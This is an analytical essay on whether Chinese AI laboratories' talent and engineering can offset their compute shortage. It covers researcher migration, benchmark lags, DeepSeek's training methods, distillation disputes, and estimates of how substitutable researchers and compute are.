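Americans can also build efficient models when they have a reason to. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The institute achieved this largely by cleaning and selecting its training data. Training compute can't be determined from parameter counts alone, so the example doesn't establish which country is more efficient. A fair test would give teams from both countries the same task and chips, but nobody has published one.

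### Chinese researchers in American laboratories

A large number of researchers trained in China doesn't automatically help Chinese laboratories, because many of those researchers work for American ones. About 35% of NeurIPS 2025 authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. When Meta set up its "superintelligence lab" in 2025, half of the lab's researchers were from China, according to a leaked staff list. The Economist checked 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one Chinese degree, though the contributors included people in marketing and design.

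Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, calls this America's "capture effect". By The Economist's figures, 32% of NeurIPS authors work in America and 35% of that group trained in China, so Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions make up about 11% of all authors. If they all moved to China, its share would rise to 48% and America's would fall to 21%. China would go from having 16% more authors than America to having 2.3 times as many. Migration could therefore change the balance faster than any expansion of Chinese universities, though nobody expects all of these researchers to move.

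The two countries also recruit differently. About 51% of the 2025 authors took their first degree in China, and 68% of those stayed, making up some 35% of all the authors. Chinese organisations employ 37% of all the authors, so more than nine in ten of the researchers working in China took their first degree there. The equivalent share in America is about one in three.

The strongest argument against a Chinese skill advantage is that American laboratories can hire the best researchers from China, India, Europe and everywhere else, whereas China hires mostly from among its own graduates. The United States could therefore have the world's best researchers without having the best schools, as long as foreign researchers want to come and are allowed to stay.

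### Who stays and who goes home

Most Chinese researchers who settled in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, tracked the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from a Chinese university and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

Official data also show that most stay. The National Science Board reports that in February 2023, 83% of Chinese citizens who had earned American science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas about five years earlier still lived in the United States, as did 85% of those who had graduated about ten years earlier. Newer figures cover only graduates' plans and don't separate Chinese citizens from other foreign graduates. ITIF's *Don't Push STEM Talent Out* (2026) reports that in 2024, 90% of foreign computer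 science doctoral graduates with firm plans intended to stay in America.

The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This doesn't contradict the Carnegie result, because Carnegie followed people who were already in America by 2019, while The Economist's sample includes younger researchers and people who studied in other countries. The Economist's sample also leaves out anyone who joined an American laboratory that rarely publishes, which probably makes returning look more common than it is.

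The larger change is that fewer researchers leave China. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* cites an early MacroPolo analysis showing that the number of Chinese AI researchers had grown tenfold in a decade but most lived abroad. Among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from a Chinese university, the share working or studying in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025.

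DeepSeek has become the symbol of this home-grown generation. The Economist says that none of the core contributors to its R1 model had a foreign degree. But in the Hoover Institution's data, only ten of the 31 people in the core group had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, compared with 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose affiliations are known. Many of the rest may have been abroad only briefly. The first edition of Johnston and Zegart's study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

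Still, the 80 authors who have had an American affiliation are the most accomplished group in the Hoover Institution's sample, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. The study also found that 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. That figure can't be used as the return rate for Chinese researchers in general, because anyone who writes papers for DeepSeek has very likely chosen to work in China.

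Even a few returnees can matter if they are the right people, and a headcount doesn't show this because it counts a company founder the same as a graduate student. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in the Carnegie sample who went back, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Of the others, one founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

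Policy in both countries is pushing towards separation. Chinese students and researchers in America have faced visa delays and accusations of spying since 2018. In a 2021 survey, 42% of Chinese researchers at American universities said they felt racially profiled by the government. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. The same year, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China.

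America's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's data. The data exclude people in China, so they are better evidence that America is losing its appeal worldwide than that it is losing people to China.

China's Qiming Plan offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Travel limits may keep skilled people in China, but also make it harder for them to learn what American laboratories are doing.

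The early-career researchers who spoke to The Economist after moving back to China preferred, on balance, the job market there and being near their families. Some still thought America had the better research environment, and some complained about long hours and fierce competition at Chinese firms.

### Is the lead really two to four times?

The AI Futures Project's figure is an assumption, and most of the headcounts don't support it. Digital Science's count does fall within the range, with or without students. Counts of doctorates and of NeurIPS authors by workplace both show China ahead by less than a fifth, and Zhang's count shows it behind. None of these sources counts the technical staff of the leading laboratories, who matter most in a research race.

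The range could become more realistic. The Economist calculates that if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers based in China will outnumber those based in America by two to one in 2028. China's position relative to America would have to improve as quickly between 2025 and 2028 as it did in the previous three years. That pace may not continue, because part of the recent gain came from more graduates staying in China, and 68% already stay, so that share has less room to rise.

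The data support a Chinese advantage in numbers, probably modest among established researchers and larger among students. They also show that China can now train frontier researchers without sending them to America. Among the very best researchers, the evidence suggests the two countries are closer to parity than to a Chinese lead, and many of the strongest Chinese-trained researchers work for American laboratories. We can't tell from headcounts whether Chinese engineers get more out of each chip.

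## What have Chinese laboratories achieved with less compute?

Chinese laboratories' models are better evidence of engineering skill than headcounts are. These laboratories have worked with far fewer chips than American ones for years, which is the closest we have to a natural test of whether skill can offset a lack of compute. If their models still come close to American ones, something other than chips must be making up part of the difference. That could be skill, or ideas and data from American laboratories.

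### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Since 2023, American laboratories have built every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Its data run to December 2025.

The newer, often-cited figure of four months measures a different gap, between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Among models released that April, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max 150.2, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 149.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

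The lag of open-weight models includes American open models and leaves out Chinese models with private weights. It is a fair proxy for China's lag because most of the strongest open models are currently Chinese. That may change, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private. If they do, open-weight comparisons will make China look further behind than it is.

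The choice of benchmark matters even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and included unpublished ones that developers can't train on. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

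Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier.

CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but others have noticed the same pattern. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent Chinese models from outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting the models itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' scores.

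Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tests range from four to ten months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026), puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different set of cyber tests.

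| Period or date | What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Best Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |
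| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is stronger than GLM-5.2 but well short of the frontier on cyber tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29.

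A lag in months can hide a large gap in ability. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model does now. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to reach today's American frontier, which nobody knows yet. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example using June figures from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with an American model that was only 3.4 months old, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

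All these comparisons also use models that outsiders can test. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), said in January 2026 that the gap might be widening, because American companies have many models they haven't released. Chinese companies presumably hold some back too. A laboratory can use an unreleased model for its own research, so in a research race unreleased models matter as much as public ones.

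Tang was speaking at the Beijing conference where Lin Junyang complained about compute. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, researchers at the conference saw less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. One speaker thought even that might be very optimistic. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful, saying the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese.

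### How DeepSeek saves compute

A lag of four to eight months is short for laboratories with perhaps a tenth of their rivals' compute. DeepSeek has explained part of how it stays this close in unusually detailed technical reports. Three of its methods account for much of the compute it saves.

The first is the sparse expert layer. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters, or weights, on every token. DeepSeek instead divides most of the parameters among many small networks called experts. At each expert layer, a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few that score highest. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 256 experts in each of these layers. Each token goes to eight of them, plus one more that processes every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its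 671 billion parameters on a given token.

DeepSeek measured the saving on its earlier V2 model, which took 172,800 chip-hours to train on a trillion tokens, 42.5% fewer than the 300,600 for the company's previous dense model. V2 also performed better. Google researchers had published the basic mixture-of-experts design in 2017. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and later found a better way to spread work evenly among them.

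The next method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. As a model writes, it stores lists of numbers about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a long conversation these lists fill up the chip's memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once. DeepSeek trained V2 to compress the lists into a much shorter one and store only that. V2 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with the 32,768 it would store with ordinary attention.

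V2 needed 93% less memory for this purpose than the previous dense model, partly because DeepSeek also stored each number less precisely. Its maximum output speed was almost six times as high. The benefit comes mostly when a model is generating text, so it lowers the cost of serving users and of training methods in which the model writes many attempts at a problem.

DeepSeek also trained V3 with less precise arithmetic, using 8-bit numbers for most multiplications where laboratories usually used 16-bit numbers. A chip can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, but they can take so few values that one unusually large entry can make the small ones around it round to zero. To limit this rounding error, DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks, gave each block its own scale, and regularly added up partial results at higher precision. In trial runs on smaller models, the training error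 stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit arithmetic gave. The faster multiplications cut total training time by less than half, because other parts of training still ran at higher precision.

This work took real engineering skill, and some of it was a response to the export controls. DeepSeek reported training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for sale in China, with slower links between chips. To work around the slow links, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips.

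It is harder to say how far ahead of American engineers DeepSeek's methods put it. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) concludes that some of the methods were new, but that American companies had already discovered others and kept them secret. American universities soon reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, and American companies began adapting the methods to their own models. Any lead DeepSeek had in these techniques was therefore probably brief.

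### Six million dollars and 1.6 billion

Both of the DeepSeek figures that the AI Futures Project mixed up, $6 million and $1.6 billion, may be right. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said in its report that this figure left out earlier research and test runs.

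The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. CSIS notes that SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, who put the company's stock at about 50,000 recent Nvidia chips of various kinds. Servers last for years and can train many models, so their price shouldn't be expected to match the cost of one training run. If the chip estimate is right, V3's final training run used about 4% of those chips for two months.

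The experiments that led to V3 must have used a lot of compute too. DeepSeek hasn't published how much, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more on compute for experiments than for final training runs. So although a small final run is good evidence that a model is efficient, it is weak evidence that the research behind it took little compute.

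Comparing final training runs is fairer. Meta reported that its dense model Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s. DeepSeek's V3 trained on about as much text in less than a tenth of the chip-hours and beat Llama on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. So DeepSeek was far more efficient than Meta in 2024. But Meta had chosen a dense design because it was simpler and more stable to train, and the leading American laboratories don't publish their chip-hours.

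Running costs for newer models follow a similar pattern. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, but Opus is an expensive flagship. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of about the same ability, and found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Most of the apparent advantage disappears when the American model is also built to be cheap. Prices also include each company's profit margin, so they are only a rough guide to how much compute a model uses.

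### How much of it came from America?

Even if Chinese models use compute efficiently, Chinese researchers may have learned some of the techniques for doing so from American laboratories.

Sometimes a laboratory can match a rival's advance just from knowing that it is possible. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published little about how it built o1, but several laboratories had their own versions within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

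However, copying a new American method takes time. A Chinese laboratory that understood the method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and American laboratories would make further progress in that time.

Researchers also carry ideas between laboratories when they change jobs. Yao moved from OpenAI to Tencent, but more researchers probably move the other way, to richer laboratories. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China.

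In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was building a start-up in China. His conviction isn't evidence that the leading Chinese models depend on theft, and no public evidence links any of them to stolen American weights.

Distillation is probably the most important channel, and it can work well with surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used outputs from R1 to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Based on this and other evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" but doesn't close it.

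In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used intermediaries to hide their identities and get around its access restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and both accusers compete with the companies they named.

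Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have got 100 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve a model meaningfully. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long, it got little more than 1 billion. Epoch estimates the amount needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion, so Claude's answers can't explain much of DeepSeek's success, although DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models.

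None of the three Chinese companies appears to have published a detailed reply. DeepSeek had answered earlier suspicions about R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the model. The company denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying V3 model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A former ByteDance researcher, cited by Anthropic, was more open, saying that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own data. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal, which suggests that the law isn't settled.

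Distillation could help explain why Chinese models do worse on some tests than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. This is plausible because American companies restrict what their models will reveal about cyberattacks, which would leave a rival with fewer good answers to copy. But nobody has shown that distillation is the cause, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into cyber tasks.

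### What is left for skill to explain?

A widely repeated remark by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, suggests that Chinese laboratories were getting less out of each chip than American ones. In a July 2024 interview with Waves, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, Liang estimated that China's best laboratories needed twice as much compute as the world's best because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Multiplying the two gives the figure people usually quote, that Chinese laboratories need up to four times the compute for equal results.

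Liang was describing a handicap in addition to having fewer chips. DeepSeek had already published V2, so he presumably knew how much compute its methods could save. But he couldn't see inside American laboratories and gave no calculation. The interview also came before V3 and R1, so it is a poor guide to the current situation.

Later Chinese models look much better. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months before, scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison is rough, but Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute.

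Part of that reduction came from Kimi K2.5's later release. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the compute any competent laboratory needed would have fallen by a factor of about 1.7 by the time Kimi K2.5 came out. That leaves a factor of six or seven to explain.

Skill could account for all of the unexplained factor, or for very little of it. If distillation cut compute several-fold, that would explain most of the factor, and the copier's total leaves out the compute that an American company spent on the original model. Kimi K2.5 may also be weaker than its score suggests, as V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 proved to be on unpublished tests. Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and if the true figure were half as large, the unexplained factor would halve too.

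The Chinese record involves more than copying, though. Working out how o1 might function and then building a rival in months is difficult, and many well-funded companies elsewhere didn't manage it. In late 2025 CAISI observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the country's frontier, so the record doesn't depend on a single exceptional team. The models are also useful outside benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

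The short lag is good evidence that Chinese researchers are skilled enough to stay close with far less compute, at least while they can learn from American models. It is much weaker evidence that they could catch up. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, and expects laboratories with more compute to keep finding new methods at least as fast as those with less. Chinese laboratories would provide better evidence against this expectation if they kept the same lag after losing access to American models, and the best evidence if they took the lead, because they would then have no stronger model to copy.

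## How much compute can research skill replace?

Chinese laboratories have stayed within several months of American ones on perhaps a tenth of the compute, but their models alone don't show how much of that is due to skill. Another approach is to estimate what a laboratory loses when it has fewer chips, and how much of that loss more or better researchers could recover. Economists have a standard tool for such questions, and several groups have applied it to AI research since 2025.

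### How people and chips combine

The tool is a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. For AI research the inputs are experiment compute, K, and labour, L, and the output is research effort, F(K, L). Software improves faster when research effort is higher and more slowly as new ideas get harder to find. The usual formula is:

F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

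The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort for any σ, but σ matters when a laboratory has plenty of one input and little of the other.

Suppose an American laboratory has one unit of compute and one of labour, weighted equally, so its research effort is 1. A Chinese laboratory has a fifth of the compute and four times the labour. If σ is 2.58, the Chinese laboratory's effort is 1.64. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of compute times labour, and its effort is 0.89. If σ is close to 0, the scarcer input limits effort, so its effort is about 0.2 and the extra people add almost nothing.

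When σ is below 1, extra labour can also raise research effort only up to a limit. With σ at 0.5, the Chinese laboratory's effort is 0.38, and an infinite staff would raise it only to 0.40. A large staff can therefore make up for a large shortage of chips only if σ is above 1 or not far below it.

### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they describe as a first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They collected 27 firm-years of data (a firm-year is one laboratory in one year) on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

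Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory that can easily use chips in place of people should buy many more chips per employee, while one that can't should keep the ratio nearly fixed. If a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads to a 2% rise in compute per employee, σ is 2. Their estimate from this comparison was 2.58, which would make people and chips very good replacements for each other.

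But a given amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as models grow. An idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, so researchers have to test it at close to the size they plan to build. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate with a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. They calculated this by dividing its research compute by its training compute. They also allowed for researchers extrapolating from smaller tests, which doesn't affect the estimate unless researchers get better at it over time.

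Measured this way, experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers, yet laboratories have spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace missing experiments at all.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be 1. Another way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, although it is below 1 and the main result is above 1. The table applies these values to the Chinese laboratory in the example, with compute and labour still counting equally.

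| σ | Source of the value | Effort with a fifth of the compute and four times the labour | Labour needed to match the American laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, main estimate with raw compute | 1.64 | 2.2 times |
| 1.49 | Whitfill and Wu, data from 2020 on | 1.27 | 2.9 times |
| 1 | Dividing line | 0.89 | 5 times |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, other compute prices | 0.78 | 7.4 times |
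| Near 0 | No substitution | 0.2 | No amount is enough |

The data are poor. Headcounts include operations and product staff, many salaries come from job adverts and pay websites, and the mix of chips at each laboratory is partly guesswork. DeepSeek is the only Chinese laboratory in the data, and it appears only for 2023 and 2024. The study also treats all workers as equally skilled, so neither estimate shows what better researchers are worth.

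Whitfill and Wu's weakest number is their estimate of research compute. They relied on one news report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. Epoch AI's account of the same year suggests that OpenAI used more compute for experiments and other research than for final training runs.

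This assumption weakens the near-zero estimate the most. It fixes the number of near-frontier experiments for the whole period, so research compute rises and falls exactly with training compute. Once Whitfill and Wu control for training compute, prices can explain only changes in headcount, so a result near zero isn't surprising.

### What a smaller laboratory loses

A Chinese laboratory with a fifth of an American laboratory's chips has a fifth of its research input if that input is measured in raw compute. When experiments are counted relative to model size instead, the gap also depends on how large a model the Chinese laboratory is trying to build.

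If a Chinese lab trains its models with a fifth of its American rival's compute, each experiment also needs only a fifth as much, so the lab can run as many experiments as its rival. It could then improve its algorithms just as fast, even with σ near 0. But its effective compute would stay at a fifth of its rival's, because it would be applying those algorithms to a fifth of the training compute. Quadrupling the staff wouldn't help, because the number of experiments would still limit the pace of algorithmic progress.

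The Chinese laboratory could instead try to match the American model's size. Whitfill and Wu assume a one-to-three ratio of research to training compute, so an American laboratory with one unit for research has three for training. The Chinese laboratory has 0.8 units in total for both. Even if it stopped all experiments, a training run of the same size would take it almost four times as long. Training a smaller model is more realistic, and the laboratory could then keep up in algorithms while remaining behind in capability.

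### How low could σ be?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that if σ is only slightly below 1, at 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most a factor of about 30. At that σ, the Chinese laboratory in the earlier example would need 11 times the labour to draw level. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate of this parameter.

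A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that low values of σ are hard to reconcile with history. The compute available for AI experiments has varied by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the human labour devoted to frontier research has varied by three or four. If chips are the scarce input now, they must have been thousands of times scarcer relative to people at the start of that period. A low σ would then imply that hiring more researchers was almost pointless throughout the 2010s, which is hard to believe.

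I find this persuasive against a low σ for raw compute. It is much less persuasive against the experiments version, because models were also tiny in the early 2010s, so even a small stock of chips could run many frontier experiments.

The disagreement continued into 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still list experiment compute as only a possible bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu are co-authors, so they evidently don't think their estimates settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also says only that experiment compute "could be a strong complement to research labor", citing Whitfill and Wu.

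### A thousand times the talent, 25 times the speed

The AI Futures Project used a different method to conclude that China's talent would barely matter. Its figure of 25 comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*. They imagined a company whose AIs are each as good as its best human researcher, work 30 times as fast and outnumber its staff 30 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 900, which the AI Futures Project rounded to 1,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimated the effect on software progress step by step.

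They began by assuming that every researcher became 30 times faster but no chips were added. Each researcher would then have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour's worth of work. They used two informal polls to estimate how much having less compute would slow research. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times more compute would speed up the respondent's research by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would cut research to 60% of its current speed.

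Kokotajlo and Lifland thought frontier research depends more on compute than the respondents' work did, so they lowered the 60% to 40%, then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times the speed at 22% efficiency gives roughly a sevenfold gain.

The next step multiplies the number of researchers by 30 without adding chips. The extra people can design experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, think harder about the results and pursue theoretical work that needs little compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would triple progress, with a range of 1.5 to 6 times. In their estimate, raising everyone to the level of the best researcher would multiply progress by a further 2.5.

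Together these three factors give about 52. But the AIs would mostly be copies of each other and might share the same blind spots, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the total by a factor they "wildly" guessed to be between 0.28 and 0.95. The result was 26, with a 90% range from 8 to 139.

They also tried two other methods. One started from a survey of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies and gave 24. The other multiplied separate improvements together and gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. They settled on 25, a careful guess that relies on a handful of opinions.

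### Does a factor of two to four barely register?

A talent advantage of two to four times could still matter even if the 25-fold figure is right. The AI Futures Project's comparison makes a factor of four look tiny by setting it beside a thousandfold increase, which is about ten doublings. If ten doublings make progress 25 times faster, each one makes it about 1.4 times faster on average, and two make it 1.9 times faster.

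This calculation is too generous to China, though, since the 25-fold figure includes faster and better researchers as well as more of them. Only the threefold gain from parallel labour comes from headcount. Suppose, for illustration, that a given percentage change in staff or compute always has the same proportional effect on progress. If 30 times the staff triples progress, then doubling the staff multiplies it by 1.25 and quadrupling it by 1.56. If a tenth of the compute cuts progress to 40%, a fifth of the compute cuts it to 53%.

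| American compute advantage | Chinese software progress with equal staff (US = 1) | With two to four times the staff | Staff needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.76 | 0.95–1.19 | 2.3 times |
| 5 times | 0.53 | 0.66–0.82 | 7.3 times |
| 7 times | 0.46 | 0.58–0.72 | 11 times |

On these figures, the extra staff would roughly offset a twofold compute gap but not a fivefold one. The AI Futures Project forecast that the leading American company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as a Chinese national project. If that forecast and Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses are right, a talent advantage of two to four times would be about enough to cancel the American lead in the pace of software progress. The American company would still have more compute for training and running its models.

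The table assumes that experiment compute shrinks in proportion to total compute and that researchers in both countries are equally good. It also applies Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses well outside their original setting. They estimated the threefold gain for researchers who were already working 30 times faster and so were very short of compute. Extra people may be more useful in an ordinary laboratory. Treating the effects as constant is also a simplification, since it gives 26% for a thirtieth of the compute, while the forecast gives 22%.

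The result for a fivefold gap is also sensitive to the estimates used. If a tenth of the compute cuts progress to 60%, as the Slack poll suggested, a fifth cuts it to 70%, and four times the staff would more than make up for that. Four times the staff would also be enough if the 40% figure is right but 30 times the staff speeds up progress sixfold, the top of the forecast's range. At the bottom of that range, with the same 40% figure, quadrupling the staff speeds up progress by only 18%, which isn't enough to offset even a twofold gap.

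### What better researchers are worth

Better researchers may be a more promising substitute for chips than more researchers. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected four.

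A real company already has a mix of abilities, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it already had part of this gain and estimated the remaining improvement at a factor of 2.5. Under the same constant-effect assumption as before, a company would need 17 times as many ordinary researchers to get the same improvement from headcount. That improvement would also more than offset a fivefold compute gap. No country could fill a laboratory with people as good as its rival's best, but the comparison suggests that a moderate difference in researcher quality could matter more than a large difference in numbers.

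Choosing better experiments, which depends on research taste, accounted for a factor of 3.25 out of the 6.25. The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released in December 2025, multiplies the number of experiments a company runs by the average research taste of its staff. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine the number of experiments. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is about 0.87, so extra coders soon run short of compute, but better taste raises the value of every experiment. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher.

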